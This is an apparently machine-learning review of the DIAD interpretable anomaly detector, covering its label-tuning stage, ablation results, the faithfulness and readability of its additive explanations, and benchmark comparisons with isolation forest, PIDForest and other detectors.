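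The public code for NODE-GAM doesn't settle the scale of the tree outputs, the number of random points or the meaning of the dropout rate in DIAD, and Chang and colleagues do not appear to have released separate code for DIAD. The online documentation for NODE-GAM lists a component called EMoid15Temp, which by its name is an entmoid with a temperature, so the package may contain the sharper splits that DIAD needs. The package's examples train classifiers and regressors on labelled data. It is also unclear how the splits can move again once they are hard, as they must when an analyst supplies labels and training resumes.

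## Correcting the detector with a few labelled anomalies

Without labels, DIAD ranks records in sparse regions as the most anomalous, but these may not be the ones an analyst wants to find. A bank's rarest payments may be house deposits, while a thief testing a stolen card makes €1 payments that look like thousands of others. DIAD therefore has an optional second stage of training, which adjusts the trained detector to rank a few known anomalies above normal records.

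### The AUC loss

The obvious goal for this stage is a high AUC, the share of anomaly-normal pairs that the detector ranks correctly. But gradient descent can't maximise the AUC directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the derivative is zero, as it is for a hard split. Chang and colleagues instead minimise the average amount by which normal records outscore anomalies:

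L = 1/(|P| · |N|) · Σₚ Σₙ max( S(n) − S(p), 0 )

Here P is the set of labelled anomalies, N is the set of labelled normal records, and S is the anomaly score. Take two frauds with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest payments with scores of 0.6 and 0.1:

| Fraud | Honest payment | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
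| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The loss is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Its derivative is +1/4 with respect to the honest payment that scored 0.6 and −1/4 with respect to the fraud that scored 0.4, so gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the second. The other two payments are already in the right order, so they don't affect the gradient.

This loss suits rare classes because it compares anomalies with normal records. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, averages over individual records. If 10 of 10,000 records are anomalies, a model that gives every record a probability of 0.1% has a cross-entropy of only 0.008, compared with 0.69 for one that gives every record 50%, although neither model distinguishes anomalies from normal records. The AUC loss pairs each anomaly with each of the 9,990 normal records, so the two classes have equal total weight.

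The loss can fall without the ranking improving, a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. Halving every score halves the loss but leaves the ranking unchanged, and a detector that gives every record the same score has a loss of zero. DIAD is partly protected against this because training starts from a working detector and Chang and colleagues use validation data to choose between models.

### Upsampling, and why the splits should move

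If 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a random batch of 2,048 contains three or four frauds on average, and about 3% of batches contain none, leaving no pairs to compare. Chang and colleagues upsample the anomalies, repeating them until each batch has about as many anomalies as normal records. For the AUC loss, this doesn't change the balance between the classes, because the sum and the number of pairs grow by the same factor, but it makes the gradient less noisy, since every batch then includes nearly all the known anomalies. For cross-entropy, it also gives the anomalies more weight.

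Das and colleagues had earlier used labels to adjust the leaf values of an isolation forest while keeping its trees fixed, which limits what the labels can correct. Suppose a tree splits at €500 because few payments exceed that amount, but the known frauds are all between €300 and €400. Those frauds share a leaf with €20 payments, so this tree gives both the same score whatever the leaf's value. Moving the threshold to €300 separates them. Chang and colleagues tune the splits and the leaf values together, so back-propagation can move the threshold as long as the splits are soft again at this stage.

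### Results with 5 to 120 labelled anomalies

Chang and colleagues tested the second stage on 15 datasets. They split each dataset ten times into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data. In the training data, they labelled between 5 and 120 anomalies and enough normal records to match the dataset's anomaly rate. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, for example, five labelled frauds would come with about 2,900 payments labelled as legitimate.

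They compared DIAD with three alternatives:

- the same additive network trained only on the labels, without the search for sparse regions
- CST, a network that also learns to give similar predictions for an unlabelled record and for copies of it with some values replaced
- DevNet, a network trained to score normal records near zero and anomalies at least five standard deviations above a reference average

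The table shows the average AUC.

| Labelled anomalies | DIAD | DIAD without the first stage | CST | DevNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.1% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 89.4% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 15 | 90.0% | 87.6% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| 30 | 90.4% | 88.3% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| 60 | 89.4% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 85.4% |

Five labelled anomalies raised DIAD's AUC by 2.3 points, and the next 115 added only 1.6. The first stage added 3.2 points with 5 anomalies and 2.2 with 120, and it helped on every dataset except Census. DIAD's average rank among the four methods was between 1.2 and 1.3 throughout, so a few very favourable datasets can't explain its lead.

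All four methods do worse with 60 anomalies than with 30, which is odd. The averages may not cover the same datasets at every count, in which case part of the change from one row to the next comes from the choice of datasets. For example, Satimage-2, which Chang and colleagues use in their unsupervised tests, has only about 70 anomalies, so 64% of it would contain about 45, fewer than the 60 needed.

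They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Labelled anomalies | 5 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Cross-entropy only | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| No upsampling | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Only leaf values tuned | 84.8% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Sparsity not rescaled | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

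With 5 labelled anomalies, restricting tuning to the leaf values lowers the result by 4.6 points to 84.8%, which is below the 87.1% DIAD reached without any labels. This restricted version needs more than 60 labelled anomalies to do better than no tuning. Fixed splits can explain why labels help less, but not why they make the result worse, and the paper offers no explanation.

Rescaling reduces the number of steps Adam needs to change a leaf value. The learning rate limits the size of each step, and the highest rate that Chang and colleagues tried in this stage was 0.005. At that rate, moving a rescaled leaf value from 1 to −1 takes about 400 steps, but moving an unscaled sparsity of 250 down to zero takes about 50,000.

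The choice of loss matters less than the paper suggests. With 15 labelled anomalies, the AUC loss alone averages 89.4% and cross-entropy alone averages 89.3%. The full method, which uses whichever of the two does better in validation, averages 90.0%. It could only beat both averages by using different losses in different cases.

### How many labels the result really needs

The main objection to these results is that they relied on more labels than the five labelled anomalies. Chang and colleagues chose between models using a validation set that was a fully labelled 16% of each dataset. In a dataset the size of the European card payments, that is about 45,600 payments, 79 of them fraudulent. Someone with that many labelled frauds would use them for training rather than only five.

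Chang and colleagues answer this by repeating the experiment with smaller validation sets. This table shows the average AUC with five labelled anomalies in the training data:

| Validation set | DIAD | Without the first stage | CST | DevNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of the data | 89.4% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| 8% | 89.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| 4% | 89.0% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 82.0% |

DIAD loses only 0.4 points, and its lead over the others grows slightly. But even 4% of the card payments would include about 20 frauds, four times as many as in the training data. The same is true of Thyroid, which has roughly 500 anomalies.

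Even with the smaller validation sets, the results depend on labels in two other ways. Chang and colleagues chose the learning rate and the loss with 120 labelled anomalies, then reused those choices for the runs with 5 to 60. They also used validation labels to pick the best first-stage model from a random search, so even the 87.1% in the row for zero anomalies depends on labels. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures because all the methods had access to the validation set, though DevNet's search covered only three learning rates. Nobody has shown how well DIAD performs with five labelled anomalies in total and default settings for everything else.

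### Where sparsity and the labels disagree

Because the model is additive both before and after tuning, an analyst can plot a feature's old and new curves on the same axes. The difference between them is exactly how much tuning on the labels changed that feature's contribution.

In Donors, the labelled anomalies are the best 5% of the school funding proposals. After tuning, the curves for "Great Chat" and "Great Messages Proportion" kept their direction and became steeper, so the labels were consistent with sparsity on these two features. The curve for "Fully Funded" reversed, so full funding raised the score instead of lowering it.

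Thyroid has 7,200 patients and six features, and the labelled anomalies are patients described as "hyperfunctioning". Chang and colleagues show four of the curves:

| Feature | More anomalous before tuning | More anomalous after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | high values | high values, more strongly |
| T4U | high values | low values |
| TBG | high values | low values |
| TT4 | high values | low values |

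High values of all four features are rare, so the first stage treats them as anomalous. The labels confirm this only for T3. This mismatch may help explain why DIAD without labels did worse on Thyroid than PIDForest or isolation forest, although both also look for sparse or isolated records.

The tuned curves treat low TT4 as a sign of a "hyperfunctioning" thyroid, which is medically strange, and the paper doesn't address this. TT4 measures total thyroxine, a hormone that an overactive thyroid usually produces in excess, so low TT4 would fit an underactive thyroid better. The labels may be misnamed, or the TT4 curve may be compensating for another curve, since the four measurements are related. An analyst who saw this plot could ask a doctor before using the detector, but would have no reason to ask if they saw only a rise in AUC.

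### Editing a curve by hand

When sparsity and the labels conflict on a feature, Chang and colleagues suggest either leaving that feature out of the search for sparse regions or editing its curve by hand.

In the payment example scored by hand earlier, the hour adds 0.90 to the score at night and −0.10 by day. A card company whose customers mostly work in bars might decide that late payments are not suspicious and redraw the hour's curve as a flat line at −0.10. The score of the €900 payment to a kiosk at 3 a.m. then falls from 2.65 to 1.65. The scores of all other night-time payments also fall by 1.00, and daytime scores stay the same. If the model had heatmaps involving the hour, the company would have to check those too, because part of the effect of night could remain there.

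Editing a curve doesn't require labels, but measuring whether the edit helped does. Editing is most useful when someone knows why a curve is wrong, as with the drop in risk at a PFratio of 332, which came from filled-in values. In DIAD, each curve is the sum of many trees' outputs, so the simplest way to edit one is to save the curves as lookup tables and change an entry. Further training of the trees would not include the change.

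Chang and colleagues point to GAM Changer, an interactive program for editing such curves, but they did not test an edited version of DIAD. They also say that other anomaly detectors can't be edited manually, which is true of opaque detectors but not of HBOS, where an analyst could just as easily change the height of a histogram bar.

### Weakly supervised detection in 2026

Researchers now often call this setting "weakly supervised" detection. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* presents the largest comparison, WSADBench, which covers 36 methods and 61 datasets, 47 of them tabular. It does not include DIAD or any other GAM.

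These are the average AUCs on the 47 tables for four of the methods. LimiX, like TabPFN, is a pretrained transformer for tables.

| Labelled anomalies | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX | 83.1% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95.6% |
| TabPFN | 78.8% | 88.5% | 91.1% | 95.2% |
| CatBoost | 80.0% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| DevNet | 75.9% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 90.3% |

DIAD's 89.4% and LimiX's 89.3% are not directly comparable because they come from different datasets and different conditions. WSADBench ran every method with default settings, so it used no labels to choose a model. For the classifiers and pretrained transformers, it treated all unlabelled records as normal.

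DevNet gains 6.7 points between 5 and 50 labelled anomalies in WSADBench, but only 2.4 between 5 and 120 in the DIAD paper. The different datasets may explain this, but so may the records DevNet was trained on. Chang and colleagues list DevNet as a method that can't use unlabelled records and seem to have trained it only on the labelled ones. It might have come closer to DIAD if they had also trained it on all the unlabelled records, treating them as normal.

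CatBoost's results are more of a challenge, because it beats DevNet at every count in the table despite having no special design for anomalies. Chang and colleagues included neither a boosting program nor the EBM in their tests with labels. Testing the EBM would have shown whether an analyst who wants readable plots still needs DIAD once some labels are available.

Two other recent studies also leave DIAD out of their comparisons. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests eight methods on 42 datasets with only eight labelled anomalies, which it repeats to balance each batch, much as DIAD does. Its own method, which combines TabPFN with an autoencoder, had an average rank of 1.1 by AUC, followed by TabPFN alone at 2.3 and CatBoost at 3.6. DevNet averaged 6.0. *FlexTab* (2026) describes a pretrained model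 for tables, with a version trained specifically for anomaly detection. That version leads when 1% of the anomalies are labelled and falls slightly behind general classifiers as the share approaches 100%.

Wei and Armanfard point out that DevNet and similar specialised detectors can't train without labelled anomalies, whereas DIAD's first stage needs none.

The first stage might also help with new kinds of anomaly, but nobody has tested this. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* withheld some types of anomaly from training. DevNet and two similar methods did best when the test contained only known types that were easy to tell from normal records, but fell behind boosted trees and pretrained transformers as the share of unknown types grew. DIAD first learns what is unusual in general, which should make it less dependent on the labelled types, but tuning can undo this. On Thyroid,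 high TT4 stopped counting as suspicious even though it was still rare, so the tuned detector would be less likely to find patients with high TT4 whose illness the labels didn't cover.

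## How good the explanations are

An additive structure guarantees only that an explanation is true of the detector. The explanation can still name the wrong features, and people can misread it even when it names the right ones. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to catch credit card fraud. Its detector may flag only unusually large payments and payments from new places, and a post-hoc method may then explain an alarm by the fact that the payment happened at midnight, even though the detector ignores the time. An additive detector avoids this error because its explanation is the calculation itself, but it may still flag something other than fraud.

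### DIAD's examples

Chang and colleagues explain DIAD's scores for five individual records: a mammogram, two photographs of celebrities and two network connections.

The mammogram scored high mainly for its contrast, noise and area, while the heatmap of area against grey level added only 0.05. Doctors check these images for clusters of microcalcifications, which are small, bright deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. High contrast is plausible evidence of bright spots, but high noise could just mean the image is poor. Chang and colleagues don't report whether this record was one of the labelled anomalies, so it is unclear whether DIAD flagged it for a medically relevant reason.

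In the celebrity dataset, the labelled anomalies are bald people, who make up about 3% of the pictures. DIAD's highest-scoring picture shows a man with grey hair and a receding hairline. The four strongest heatmaps combined his rosy cheeks with his moustache, goatee, necktie and sideburns, presumably because most of the people with rosy cheeks are women wearing make-up. Of these features, only the receding hairline has much to do with baldness. Chang and colleagues think DIAD was right to flag the signs of old age, and it was if an anomaly is anything rare. But the plots also show that DIAD's notion of an anomaly is a poor one for finding bald people.

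DIAD still ranks bald people fairly well, with an AUC of 77%, perhaps because many of them are older men. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this kind of success the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Readers can notice the problem in the plots but not from the AUC.

The network data has 95,000 records with 196 features, and the anomalies are backdoor attacks. One of the two highest-scoring records scored high almost entirely because of a single value, "protocol=HMP", and its other features were close to normal. HMP is an old protocol for monitoring computers on a network. An engineer can check whether HMP traffic is a threat on that network or just rare. The other record scored high for "protocol=ICMP" and "state=ECO", which contributed 1.5 and 1.2. ICMP is the protocol behind the common "ping" command,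 and ECO presumably marks an echo request, the message that "ping" sends. If so, the score counts the same fact twice.

All five records come from the extremes of their rankings, where a few large contributions are most likely to stand out. A false alarm, or a record just above the threshold, would be a harder test. Chang and colleagues left user studies to future work.

### Tests with known culprits

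Testing whether an explanation identifies the right features requires anomalies whose causes are known. Diop created such anomalies to evaluate the explanations of WAND, the detector that searches for extreme values along random mixtures of the features.

WAND's explanations come from the mixtures that flagged the record. Suppose one mixture gives the amount a weight of 0.8 and the hour a weight of 0.6, and a payment lies 5 units above the median amount and 1 unit above the median hour. The amount accounts for 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 of the deviation and the hour for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so their shares are 87% and 13%. WAND adds up these figures over all the mixtures, giving more weight to mixtures where the record was more extreme. Diop calls this the witness explanation. A second version uses the derivative of the score with respect to each feature. The two versions ranked the features similarly, with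 an average correlation of 0.80.

Some anomalies shifted each of the three or six features at fault separately. Others broke the correlation between those features, as in the detection test described earlier. Diop scored the explanations by the probability that a feature at fault receives more credit than one that is not, so random guessing would score 50%.

Real datasets don't usually label which features make a record anomalous, so Diop used a masking test on 33 of them. The test replaces the values in a flagged record with the features' medians, starting with the feature ranked highest in the explanation, and tracks how much of the anomaly score remains. It then starts from a record of medians and restores the original values in the same order. The result is the average share of the score during restoration minus the average share during masking. A good explanation makes the score fall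 and recover quickly, and a random one gets a result of about 0.

| Explanation | Separate shifts | Broken correlation | Masking test | Extra queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witness | 97.7% | 66.0% | 0.63 | 0 |
| WAND, derivative | 99.3% | 68.0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| SHAP applied to WAND | 88.7% | 63.2% | 0.52 | 9,745 |
| LIME applied to WAND | 58.5% | 50.4% | 0.34 | 600 |
| ECOD's own | 96.8% | 63.5% | 0.29 | 0 |
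| Isolation forest's own | 49.8% | 49.9% | 0.03 | 0 |

The fairest comparison in the table is between WAND, SHAP and LIME, because they explain the same detector. SHAP did worse than both of WAND's explanations in every test and took 230 milliseconds per record, compared with about 0.05 for WAND. LIME was barely better than guessing at finding separate shifts and no better than guessing at finding broken correlations.

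Diop did not test DIAD or any other GA²M. The closest method in the tests was ECOD, whose score is a sum of one term per feature once the tail is known. When features shifted separately, ECOD's terms identified them almost as well as WAND did. Isolation forest's explanations did no better than guessing. They counted the features on a record's path through each tree, giving early splits more weight, but the forest chooses those features at random. Diop notes that more elaborate explanations for isolation forests exist and might do better.

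ECOD's low result in the masking test is misleading. Consider a record with ten features, one in the most extreme 0.1% of its range and nine at their medians. ECOD gives the extreme value 6.9 and each of the others 0.69, for a total of 13.1. Masking the extreme value first is correct, but it leaves ten medians that total 6.9, or 53% of the original score. An exactly right explanation therefore gets only about 0.43. With a detector that gives a record of medians a score of zero, an equally good explanation would get about 0.90.

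Diop says ECOD got a low figure because real anomalies are rarely confined to single features. That may be part of the reason, since any explanation does badly in this test if the score is spread evenly over many features. But the test compares ECOD's explanation only with ECOD's own score, so a low figure doesn't mean the explanation is false. DIAD could get a low figure for the same reasons. The result also depends on the replacement value, and Diop used only the median.

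### Anomalies that no single feature reveals

Diop's main objection to explanations by single features is that they miss anomalies along oblique directions, where a combination of features is extreme but each value is ordinary. ECOD detected hardly any of these, so it would seldom have explained one. WAND detected most of them but explained them poorly, correctly distinguishing a feature that contributed to the anomaly from one that didn't in only 68% of comparisons.

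Pairwise terms answer this objection fully when two features are involved, as in the pump example. With three or more features, a GA²M can still represent many such anomalies, but DIAD may not learn to. Suppose the goods and the delivery charge on an invoice should add up to the total. A natural anomaly score is the square of the discrepancy:

(goods + delivery − total)² = goods² + delivery² + total² + 2 · goods · delivery − 2 · goods · total − 2 · delivery · total

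Every term on the right contains one or two features, so this is a GA²M. The same expansion works for a squared deviation along any direction, however many features that direction combines.

For an invoice with €60 of goods, €30 for delivery and a total of €120, the discrepancy is €30 and the score is 900. The three curves contribute 3,600, 900 and 14,400, and the three heatmaps contribute 3,600, −14,400 and −7,200. Centring and purification would change these numbers, but the score would still be spread over several terms that partly cancel. The explanation would be exact, but few readers would see from it that the invoice doesn't add up.

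DIAD's first stage is unlikely to find this function anyway. It rewards each tree for isolating sparse regions of the one or two features it uses, and all three pairs of values on this invoice could be common. For example, goods of €60 and a total of €120 would be normal on an invoice with €60 for delivery. In its second stage, DIAD could in principle learn the right combination of heatmaps from labelled examples of bad invoices, but nobody appears to have tested this.

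### Whether people understand the plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues asked 12 doctors at a German university hospital to review a GA²M that predicted deaths in intensive care. The doctors watched a ten-minute introductory video and then examined four curves and four heatmaps. The researchers had chosen half of these plots for agreeing with medical knowledge and half for contradicting it.

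The doctors judged 83% of 360 yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly. One statement was that a respiratory rate of 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would give 50%, so doctors who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Complicated shapes, uneven bin widths, weak effects and outliers made the plots harder to interpret.

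The doctors also had to decide which plots to keep in the model, and they disagreed about which ones contradicted medical knowledge. The researchers had expected low agreement, since the question leaves much room for judgement. The disagreement is still a problem for correcting DIAD by editing its curves, because two experts who read a curve correctly might edit it differently.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) compared GAM plots with SHAP among data scientists, the people most likely to check a detector before an organisation uses it. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Participants with GAM plots answered questions more accurately than those with SHAP, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. But Jude (2020), in a course summary of the paper, reports that data scientists tended to over-trust both tools, so confidence is weak evidence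 of understanding. An exact plot may even encourage over-trust, since a reader who sees that the contributions add up could conclude that the alarm is justified.

Tan and colleagues found in 2019 that people discovered more patterns and understood feature importance better with a GAM than with a decision tree. The 25-person study from 2026 described earlier suggests that several curves are easier to read than one heatmap, which matters for DIAD because it shows pairwise terms as heatmaps.

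Researchers who tested additive models that predict a probability through its log-odds concluded that the explanations were limited and misleading. One difficulty with log-odds is that a contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% only to 2.7%. DIAD has no link function, so a contribution of +1 always adds 1 to the score, but the score has no natural unit. Doctors can relate a risk of death to their experience, whereas a rescaled sparsity of 1.5 for "protocol=ICMP" means little except in comparison with other contributions.

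None of these studies involved an anomaly detector. An analyst reviewing alarms has to decide whether a rare value matters, which is a different task from reading a risk off a curve.

### Equally accurate models with different plots

People who read a plot correctly may still draw a conclusion that another model's plot would contradict. In their comparison of GAM algorithms, Chang and colleagues trained several models on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, to predict who would reoffend. A spline, a fused-lasso GAM and a variant of the EBM all had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%. The spline indicated a strong effect of race, while the EBM variant indicated almost none. The spline's curve for length of stay rose steeply, while the fused-lasso GAM's was flat.

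The EBM variant always improves the most useful feature next, whereas an ordinary EBM takes the features in turn. The variant may therefore never use features with modest effects, such as race, if stronger features carry much of the same information. A flat curve for race doesn't mean that such a model treats all groups alike. When the researchers removed race from an ordinary EBM, its overall loss rose by only 0.1%, so accuracy is little help in choosing between the two models' plots. The loss for the Asian defendants rose by 6%, though there were only 31 of them.

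The researchers also replaced the labels in real datasets with labels generated by known additive models, so that they could compare each learned curve with the true one. Each algorithm did best when the labels came from its own kind of model. Splines missed jumps, and tree-based models learned a jump at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Some of the dips that tree-based models found in the real intensive-care data may therefore be artifacts of the trees, although the researchers had attributed them to treatment thresholds.

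The same algorithm can also produce different plots from different random starting points. Chang and colleagues ran DIAD without labels eight times on each dataset. On Donors, the AUC had a standard error of 6.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs. Models whose AUCs differ that much can't have the same curves, so plots from a single run on Donors may not be representative. A simple precaution is to train several models and overlay their curves, as is common for neural additive models.

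### Correlated features

One reason for such disagreements is concurvity, where a function of one feature can be closely approximated by a sum of functions of the others. The duplicated column in the account of the EBM is the extreme case. An EBM splits the effect almost evenly between the two copies, but other splits fit equally well. If the true effect is 2x, a model could learn 5x from the first copy and −3x from the second, which would make the second seem to lower the risk. The predictions stay the same as long as the two columns agree.

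Purification doesn't solve this problem, because it only moves effects between a heatmap and the curves of its two features. An analyst can look for strongly correlated columns before training and either remove the duplicates or read their curves together.

In DIAD's first stage, correlated columns cause a different problem, because there is no labelled effect to divide between them and each tree looks for sparse regions on its own. A rare value recorded in two columns can therefore raise the score twice, as may have happened with ICMP and ECO. This affects the ranking as well as the explanation. A record with one odd property that appears in five columns can outrank a record with two unrelated odd properties, and an analyst who counts the contributions would think the first record had more wrong with it.

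### Fewer and simpler plots

NODE-GA²M learned 154 terms from the 17 features of MIMIC-II, more than most people would check. Dropping many such terms may reduce performance only slightly. When Hegselmann and colleagues kept only 34 of the 561 possible heatmaps in their model, its AUC fell from 85.2% to 85.0%. They measured this drop using labels, which an analyst using DIAD's first stage would not have.

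Koike also objects to the irregular shapes of the plots, and limits each term in BAM to one smooth hill or valley. Eight numbers describe each one: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths, which let the slopes differ on each side.

A BAM for survival on the Titanic has only three terms. One raises the prediction for women in first class, another lowers it for adults in third class, and the last raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three terms are

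−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92

This log-odds score corresponds to a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Nearly all of the prediction comes from the term for adults in third class, which agrees with the historical record. Koike's plots of an EBM for the same data include jagged curves for age and fare that are harder to summarise.

This simplicity reduces accuracy. With 15 terms, BAM's error on Californian house prices was 0.589, compared with 0.550 for an EBM without pairs and 0.462 for an EBM with them. On a diabetes dataset, BAM's AUC of 82.4% was no better than logistic regression's 82.5%. A broad, smooth hill would also hide the drop in risk at a PFratio of 332, which was useful because it was irregular.

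Koike did not test whether people understand BAM better. The doctors had difficulty with complicated shapes, which supports the argument for simple ones, but they had little trouble with most of the plots they saw. BAM's terms can also overlap: two of the three terms for the Titanic data raise the prediction for women, so a reader has to combine them to find the effect of sex. Koike leaves concurvity between terms to future work. All the tests used labelled data, so it is unknown whether such simple shapes would be enough for anomaly detection. A single valley might describe one cluster of normal records well, but several clusters with gaps between them would need more terms.

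## Accuracy compared with opaque detectors

Some anomalies appear only in combinations of three or more features, so curves and two-feature heatmaps cannot show them. An opaque detector may catch them. The accuracy an analyst loses by choosing a readable score depends on how common these anomalies are and how well each detector finds the others.

### What two features cannot show

A stairwell lamp often has a switch at each end of the stairs, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose each row of a table records, as yes or no, whether each switch is up and whether the lamp is on. In normal operation, each row always has an even number of yeses, and a fault makes the number odd.

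| State | Upper switch up | Lower switch up | Lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | no | no |
| Normal | yes | no | yes |
| Normal | no | yes | yes |
| Normal | yes | yes | no |
| Fault | yes | no | no |
| Fault | no | yes | no |
| Fault | no | no | yes |
| Fault | yes | yes | yes |

If the four normal states are equally common, each feature is "yes" half the time, and the four combinations of any two features are also equally common. A fault therefore contains no unusual value or pair of values. DIAD's first stage would be unable to distinguish faults from normal states, because every region defined by one or two features has a sparsity of about 1.

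Labels would help only partly. Each combination of two values occurs once among the normal states and once among the faults, so every curve and every heatmap adds the same total to both groups. The two groups therefore have the same average score whatever shapes the model learns, and no GA²M can rank all the faults above all the normal states. If the states within each group are equally common, the highest possible AUC is 75%, which a model reaches by ranking three of the faults above all the normal states and the fourth below them.

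A nearest-neighbour detector trained on normal records, by contrast, has an AUC of 100%, because every normal state has exact copies in the training data and every fault differs from all of them. An analyst who knows the wiring could also enable the GA²M to detect the faults by adding a column for "exactly one switch is up", since a heatmap of that column against the lamp shows every fault.

It is hard to tell how common such anomalies are in practice. Detectors built on single features do fail on some datasets. On Letter, a table of 1,600 records with 32 features, Diop measured an AUC of 92.4% for a kernel density estimate, which uses distances across all the columns, but only 57.2% for ECOD. This doesn't prove that the anomalies in Letter require three features. PIDForest can combine up to ten features and reached only 66.4%, so the problem may be the search for sparse boxes rather than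 the number of features.

Artificial data gives a cleaner comparison. For OutFormer, Ding and colleagues created outliers by disturbing the dependence between features without necessarily making any value extreme. Isolation forest had an AUC of 67.7% on these outliers and nearest neighbours 84.9%, while a transformer trained on outliers of the same kind reached 99.4%. Many of the broken dependences would be visible in pairs of features, so a GA²M might find them too, but nobody seems to have tested this. In supervised prediction, limiting models to pairwise interactions reduced accuracy very little on intensive-care data but considerably on the Higgs physics data.

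### DIAD against ten other detectors

Chang and colleagues compared DIAD with ten other detectors on 18 datasets, using no labels for training or tuning. All the detectors used default settings, and the results for those that involve randomness are averages over eight runs. SCAD is the contrastive network by Shenkar and Wolf.

| Detector | Mean AUC | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| DIAD | 82.5% | 3.6 |
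| Isolation forest | 81.2% | 4.0 |
| COPOD | 81.0% | 4.2 |
| PIDForest | 80.7% | 4.4 |
| PCA | 80.5% | 4.2 |
| SCAD | 80.3% | 4.7 |
| One-class SVM | 71.0% | 6.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.6% | 6.6 |

DIAD leads on both measures, but not by much. It beat isolation forest on 11 of the 18 datasets, and if the two were equally good, DIAD would do at least this well about one time in four. Its lead in mean AUC comes entirely from two datasets, Backdoor and Donors, and isolation forest is ahead by 0.1 points on the other 16. The paper describes DIAD as better than the others on most datasets, but it has the highest AUC on only three, Satimage, Fraud and Donors.

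The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | DIAD | PIDForest | Isolation forest | PCA | SCAD | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 78.3% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 60.6% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Musk | 90.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 37.3% |
| Backdoor | 91.1% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 88.7% | 91.8% | 66.8% |
| Celeba | 77.2% | 67.1% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 75.4% | 56.7% |
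| Census | 65.6% | 53.4% | 61.9% | 66.1% | 58.4% | 64.6% |
| Donors | 87.7% | 61.1% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

DIAD loses most clearly on Vowels, where it is 19 points behind nearest neighbours, as one would expect if the speech features matter only in combination. Nearest neighbours fails just as badly on other datasets, with 37.3% on Musk and 23.1% on http, a dataset of network connections. This is probably because the anomalies in those datasets resemble one another, so each has other anomalies as close neighbours.

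DIAD's 4.8-point lead over PCA on Donors, apparently its best result, is smaller than the result's standard error of 6.2 points. Chang and colleagues did not include ECOD in their comparison. When Diop ran ECOD on Donors, it scored 88.8%, slightly more than DIAD, without training a network. DIAD's result on Backdoor is more impressive, since ECOD reached only 84.6% there.

Chang and colleagues note that DIAD tends to do well on the same datasets as SCAD, mainly the larger ones, and that its pattern of results has little in common with PIDForest's despite their shared objective. They attribute this to deep representation learning. The results for PCA, a linear method, cast some doubt on that explanation. On the four large datasets where DIAD clearly beats PIDForest (the last four in the table), PCA is within five points of DIAD and ahead of it on two. PIDForest may do worse on large datasets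 simply because each of its trees uses only about 100 records.

The paper's other deep competitor, NeuTraL AD, averaged between 63.2% and 65.6% on five datasets, depending on which of four published groups of settings the researchers used, compared with 80.0% for DIAD. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that NeuTraL AD may have done badly because its designers assumed clean training data and some labels for tuning, and they supplied neither. PIDForest averaged 83.9% on the same datasets, so DIAD was not the best readable or partly readable detector there either.

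### Fifty irrelevant columns

DIAD's advantage is clearer in the noise test from the PIDForest paper, which Chang and colleagues repeated with DIAD and other detectors.

| Detector | Thyroid | With noise | Mammography | With noise | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAD | 76.1% | 71.1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 3.5 points |
| PIDForest | 88.2% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 7.5 points |
| SCAD | 75.9% | 49.5% | 69.8% | 69.4% | 13.4 points |
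| Isolation forest | 81.4% | 64.4% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 15.6 points |
| COPOD | 77.6% | 60.5% | 90.5% | 72.4% | 17.6 points |

DIAD loses the least of these five. The one-class SVM loses even less, 2.7 points on average, but its performance on Thyroid was close to chance to begin with.

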